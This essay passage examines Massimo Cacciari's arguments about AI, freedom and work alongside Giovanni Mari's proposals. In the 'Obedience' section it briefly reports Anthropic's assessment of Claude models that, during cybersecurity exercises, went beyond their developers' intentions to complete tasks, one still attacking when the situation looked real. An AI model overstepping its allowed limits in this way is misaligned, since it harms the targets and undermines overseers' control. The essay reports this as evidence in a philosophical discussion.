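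Cacciari thought that this painful situation might lead to its own reversal, but that it would need help to do so. Without organisation, unions and representation, the new independent workers would become "the new proletariat", cut off from science as a vocation and from the "happy few" who practise it. He said that at this point the discussion had to become entirely political.

### Who would act?

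Years before the book, Cacciari had described a party that might help liberate work. In *La Politica necessaria*, a 2013 interview with Bruno Gravagnuolo published by l'Unità, he called for a "party of labour" that would represent work in its thousand forms, including that of entrepreneurs. It would need specialised knowledge and roots in people's material interests, and would have to operate like a multinational that knows where to invest. He said Italy's Democratic Party had failed to become such a party because its founders had conceived it as a slender opinion agency, and he accepted part of the blame. He has also tried to train the politicians he wants. Hernando mentions a school of political education that he founded in 2005 and, later, a European cultural centre linked to Milan's San Raffaele University.

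These are real answers to the question of who should act, but they are either small compared with the task or unsuccessful. Cacciari knew this before he wrote the book. In 2019 he told Bellusci that Italy was so far from having the right kind of politicians that the idea felt like an abstract utopia.

He says much less about how they should act. A union of couriers in Milan can bargain over pay with a platform's Italian branch, but the software that directs them and the profits from it may belong to a company abroad. To reach that company, the union would need the politics beyond the state that Cacciari asks about on page 83, and he does not describe what institutions such a politics would have. At a debate in Turin in 2025, he still held that politics must "govern and direct" technology (IHU, 2025). But at the start of *Lezione sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), he left the conflicts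 between "the great political spaces" for others to discuss.

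## What Cacciari says about artificial intelligence and jobs

Cacciari has discussed AI in talks, not in *Il lavoro dello spirito*. In July 2020, a few months after the book came out, he presented a philosophy festival on machines and said that AI would eliminate manual labour without replacing human beings. He added that a society based on the work ethic might not be ready for this. Weber's history of the *Beruf* helps explain the worry. Where people get both income and self-respect from a job, losing it harms them even if machines produce enough for everyone.

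In March 2025 Cacciari debated the philosopher Maurizio Ferraris in Turin. Martinetti (2025), who covered the evening for *La Stampa*, quotes Cacciari as saying that technology offers great new possibilities of liberation but could also turn into "a tremendous dystopia". Ferraris wanted people to stop regarding AI as an outside threat, recognise it as their own extremely powerful product, and put it to their own use. They spent most of the evening on gloomier subjects, including democracies' failure to keep up with new technology and financial power, and Martinetti thought they ended on a hopeful note out of duty.

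In *Lezione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, which the journal *Astrid Rassegna* published in 2025, Cacciari argues that AI cannot be free because it is a human product, and that this unfree intelligence is becoming the standard for human work.

### From consciousness to freedom

The lecture begins with technology in general. Cacciari defines technique in the proper sense as having a project and working out, or building, the means to carry it through. He credits humans with strategies and animals with tactics. Until recently people used technology on things outside themselves. Now they can also alter their own biology and the course of their evolution, which makes them the objects of technology as well as its subjects, and he thinks their culture has not prepared them for this. He sees AI as part of the same development because it is a human mind's attempt to make another mind.

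Cacciari admits that nobody knows what natural intelligence is, and he does not distinguish machines from people by saying that machines calculate while people feel. Anyone can see at once that an anthill is not the work of a planning intelligence like ours, but he expects this kind of intuition to fail with AI, because machines will learn to respond to people's feelings and may even learn anxiety and dreaming. He presents the issue as a famous debate between the logician Kurt Gödel, who thought the mind was more than a machine with a finite number of states, and Alan Turing, who expected the distinction to disappear as machines developed. No such debate took place, since Gödel wrote down his objection around 1972, eighteen years after Turing's death. Cacciari clearly sides with Turing about what machines will be able to do. This is a large concession, because he can no longer use a machine's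 behaviour to prove that it differs from a person.

Cacciari looks for the difference in consciousness instead. Intelligence is always directed at some object, and in consciousness it turns back on itself. A person asks themselves "who are you?" and recognizes that they are this one individual, whom nothing else can replace. Cacciari calls this knowledge consciousness of one's own singularity, and he makes it the basis of freedom. He thinks richer relations with others strengthen it, so it does not cut people off from one another.

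Cacciari allows that an AI may one day be conscious in some sense, but says it would necessarily be conscious of itself as a product. People have causes too, but he argues that the chain of causes behind any one person is too complex for anyone to determine, whereas an AI is an "absolutely determinate" product with identifiable creators. He concludes that an AI can never be free, however much it develops on its own. He considers this difference logically insurmountable, almost on a level with the principle of non-contradiction.

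### Does having a maker rule out freedom?

This step is the weakest in the lecture. Suppose a laboratory edits an embryo's genome, and the child later learns who did it and why. She has makers who chose some of her traits for their own reasons, but she can know this and still know that she is this person and nobody else. The example is relevant because Cacciari himself puts the people who modify human DNA beside the makers of AI as the great "creatives" of the century.

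Cacciari could answer that the laboratory determined only a few of her traits. But then she differs from an AI only in degree, and he also overestimates how determinate an AI is. Engineers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit an enormous quantity of human writing, rather than scripting its answers, and they often cannot explain why it gave a particular one. In any case, "indeterminable" describes what an observer can trace, so something can be indeterminable without being free, like a falling leaf whose path is too complex to reconstruct.

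Cacciari would have had a stronger argument if he had appealed to copying, which he does not do. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model at once, restart them from the same point and delete them, and it is hard to say which copy would be the irreplaceable one. But this argument depends on how people currently use AI, so it could not show in advance, as he wants to, that no artificial intelligence will ever be free.

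### Obedience

Cacciari's second argument is that nobody would spend billions of dollars to produce an AI that was free in the human sense. The companies that build AI, he says, want an intelligence that is at their disposal and obeys. It must therefore lack what Hegel called the power of negation, the ability to say no.

This is a plausible account of what companies want, but they do not always get it. The AI company Anthropic assessed a group of incidents during cybersecurity exercises and described its Claude models' actions as misaligned, meaning at odds with what their developers intended. It added that the models never departed from trying to solve the exercises, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. When its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm.

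These incidents are evidence against the claim that AI always obeys, but they leave open whether it could be free. Overstepping the developers' intentions to finish a task is not freedom in Cacciari's sense, because it is close to what he calls efficient doing (*fare efficiente*), action aimed only at succeeding in a given task. A free being could reject the task itself because of who it is. The cases in which a model tried to stop look more like this, but developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, so a refusal may also be what they intended.

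Cacciari's argument about work does not depend on the metaphysics. An employer choosing between a clerk and a program compares what each costs and how well each does the job, and the result is the same whether or not the program could ever know itself as an individual.

### Two paths

Cacciari argues that technology always brings a model of how to live and work. With AI, that model is doing things efficiently. An AI pursues one definite aim at a time, without the distractions and complications that fill a human mind, which makes it a fearsome competitor. He thinks people who want to keep working will have to become as much like it as they can. Those who do not adapt become superfluous, a word he links to the Latin *superfluens*, as if it would be good for them to flow away. Society will "assist them in some way". He contrasts them with the creatives who develop the technology and the people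 who finance and organise those creatives.

Cacciari describes the present as a crossroads. AI could free people from imposed work to pursue whatever their free consciousness desires, which he says is logically possible. Or people could model themselves on AI and try to remove the imperfections that come from being free and unpredictable. He believes the second is already happening and that all the great powers seem intent on pursuing it, though there may still be time to react. He finds it ridiculous to demonise the technology, since the same machines could serve either purpose.

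The transcript of the lecture is inconsistent about which work AI might abolish. Cacciari first asks whether AI can free people from all work that is "not necessary", by which he means any work that does not express "my singularity". A few lines later he speaks of freeing them from all "necessary" work. The transcriber may have dropped a *non*, but both expressions make sense. Most hotel cleaners need to clean rooms to pay the rent, even though the work is not necessary to them as part of who they are. Near the end of the lecture Cacciari also speaks of toil, servile work and "imposed" work, and "imposed" is the clearest name for what he has in mind. His definition depends entirely on what the work means to the person doing it, and does not consider how much other people, such as hotel guests, need it done.

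Cacciari offers no figures or examples to show that people are taking the second path, and says only that it is plain to see. Part of what he describes is old, since machines already regulated workers' movements in Marx's automatic factory. The new part would have to be the spread of this discipline to intellectual work. Imitating machines to save one's job may also hasten becoming superfluous instead of postponing it. A call-centre agent who keeps strictly to a script and a time limit is very efficient in Cacciari's sense, but is also the agent a chatbot can most easily replace.

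### Call centres and intellectual work

Call centres are a good place to look for this effect, because chatbots can do much of the same work. But Fortune (2026) reported in May that offshore call centres were still growing. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language barriers fall. For example, an early AI feature that translated eBay listings had raised exports by 17.5%. Other experts thought AI's shortcomings would keep the industry going.

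Growth in offshore centres does not rule out losses elsewhere, since a company that sends its calls abroad may be closing a centre at home. Not everyone who lost such a job would fit Cacciari's picture, either. An agent who moved to similar work at lower pay would not be superfluous, since she would still be employed, but she would be worse off without being any freer.

Besides, Cacciari had expected in 2020 that AI would eliminate manual work, and answering calls is not manual work. Giovanni Mari, a philosopher at the University of Florence, gives a reason to expect the reverse in *Il lavoro e l'Intelligenza Artificiale generativa*, a 2024 chapter on AI and work. Machines have been taking over the physical side of work for centuries, though deaths and injuries at work show how much of it remains. AI takes over thinking, so it affects the cognitive jobs that multiplied because of earlier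 automation. Mari cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs report that ranked office and administrative work as the most exposed to AI, followed by law and then by architecture and engineering. The bank estimated that AI could replace 7% of American jobs and complement another 63%. These were early forecasts, and Mari also cites a finding by David Autor and colleagues that 60% of the jobs now existing in the United States did not exist in 1940.

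The bank's list of exposed occupations also includes science and mathematics. This is awkward for Cacciari, because research mathematics is science as a vocation, which his book treats as the model of free work. His hopeful path assumes that machines will take over imposed work, but they take over whatever tasks they can do, imposed or not. Weber could still assume that calculating machines would not supply a mathematician's ideas. Once machines can supply ideas too, AI may take over work that people love while they still have to do the imposed work.

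### Freedom in work

Cacciari wants machines to free people from imposed work so that they can do something else, whereas Mari wants people to be free in their work, including work for an employer. Mari takes from Marx's *Capital* the idea that work is activity guided by a purpose the worker already has in mind. Such activity is more than a means to a product or a wage. By this standard, a hobby pursued with commitment and invention is work, while mechanical, repetitive labour is close to "non-work", however tiring it is.

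Mari uses Leibniz's notion of "blind thoughts", which he found in a book by the philosopher Remo Bodei, to explain what AI takes over. For example, people can reason about a polygon with a thousand sides, though nobody can picture one. Algebra is blind in the same way, because we move symbols about without thinking about what they stand for. Leibniz thought excellent men should not waste their time on the "servile" labour of calculation, and between 1672 and 1694 he built a machine to do it. Mari holds that generative AI produces only blind thoughts, even when nobody can tell its output from a person's. Cacciari allows for a conscious AI that knows itself as a product, but Mari says flatly that the machine has no consciousness.

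The machine's blind thought may then dominate the worker's own thinking and so replace the worker, or it may take over only the blind part of the job and leave the worker more room for judgement and invention. An accountant, for instance, might spend the day approving figures she has no way to question, or she might let the software do the sums while she considers whether her client can afford to expand.

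These outcomes resemble Cacciari's two paths, but Mari's proposal does not require imposed work to disappear first. He proposes a new social pact that would start in workplaces, where workers would help decide what their work is for. He criticises the communist tradition for supposing that the state must settle the purposes of work before free activity is possible. He also thinks the economy increasingly needs workers to be involved and take responsibility. *Libertà nel lavoro e lavoro asservito*, Baccelli's (2020) discussion of an earlier book by Mari, likewise refers to the creativity, responsibility and initiative that digital firms require.

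For most employees this is a more practical aim than Cacciari's. A hospital could give its cleaners a say over their rotas and methods this year, whereas an end to all imposed work is nowhere in sight. Cacciari would probably reply that a say over the rota does not make cleaning an expression of the cleaner's singularity. That is true, but very few jobs have ever met that standard.

The weak point in Mari's case is his confidence that firms will keep needing people. He writes that workers, in a certain sense, no longer have labour power to sell, because it is already in the machine, and he sees this as a chance to stop treating labour as a commodity. But somebody owns the machine, and people with nothing to sell its owner are poorly placed to negotiate a social pact. They could bargain with their creativity as long as it stayed scarce. Employers usually pay for the result, though, and Mari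 himself concedes that the difference between blind and conscious thoughts does not always show in it.

Ownership may therefore matter as much as how people divide tasks with machines. Baccelli mentions the RepRap project, which made 3D printers available as open source from 2005. Its inventor, Adrian Bowyer, said it would let the proletariat take back the means of production. A worker can keep a 3D printer at home, but the most capable AI systems cost billions of dollars to develop, and they run in data centres owned by a few companies.
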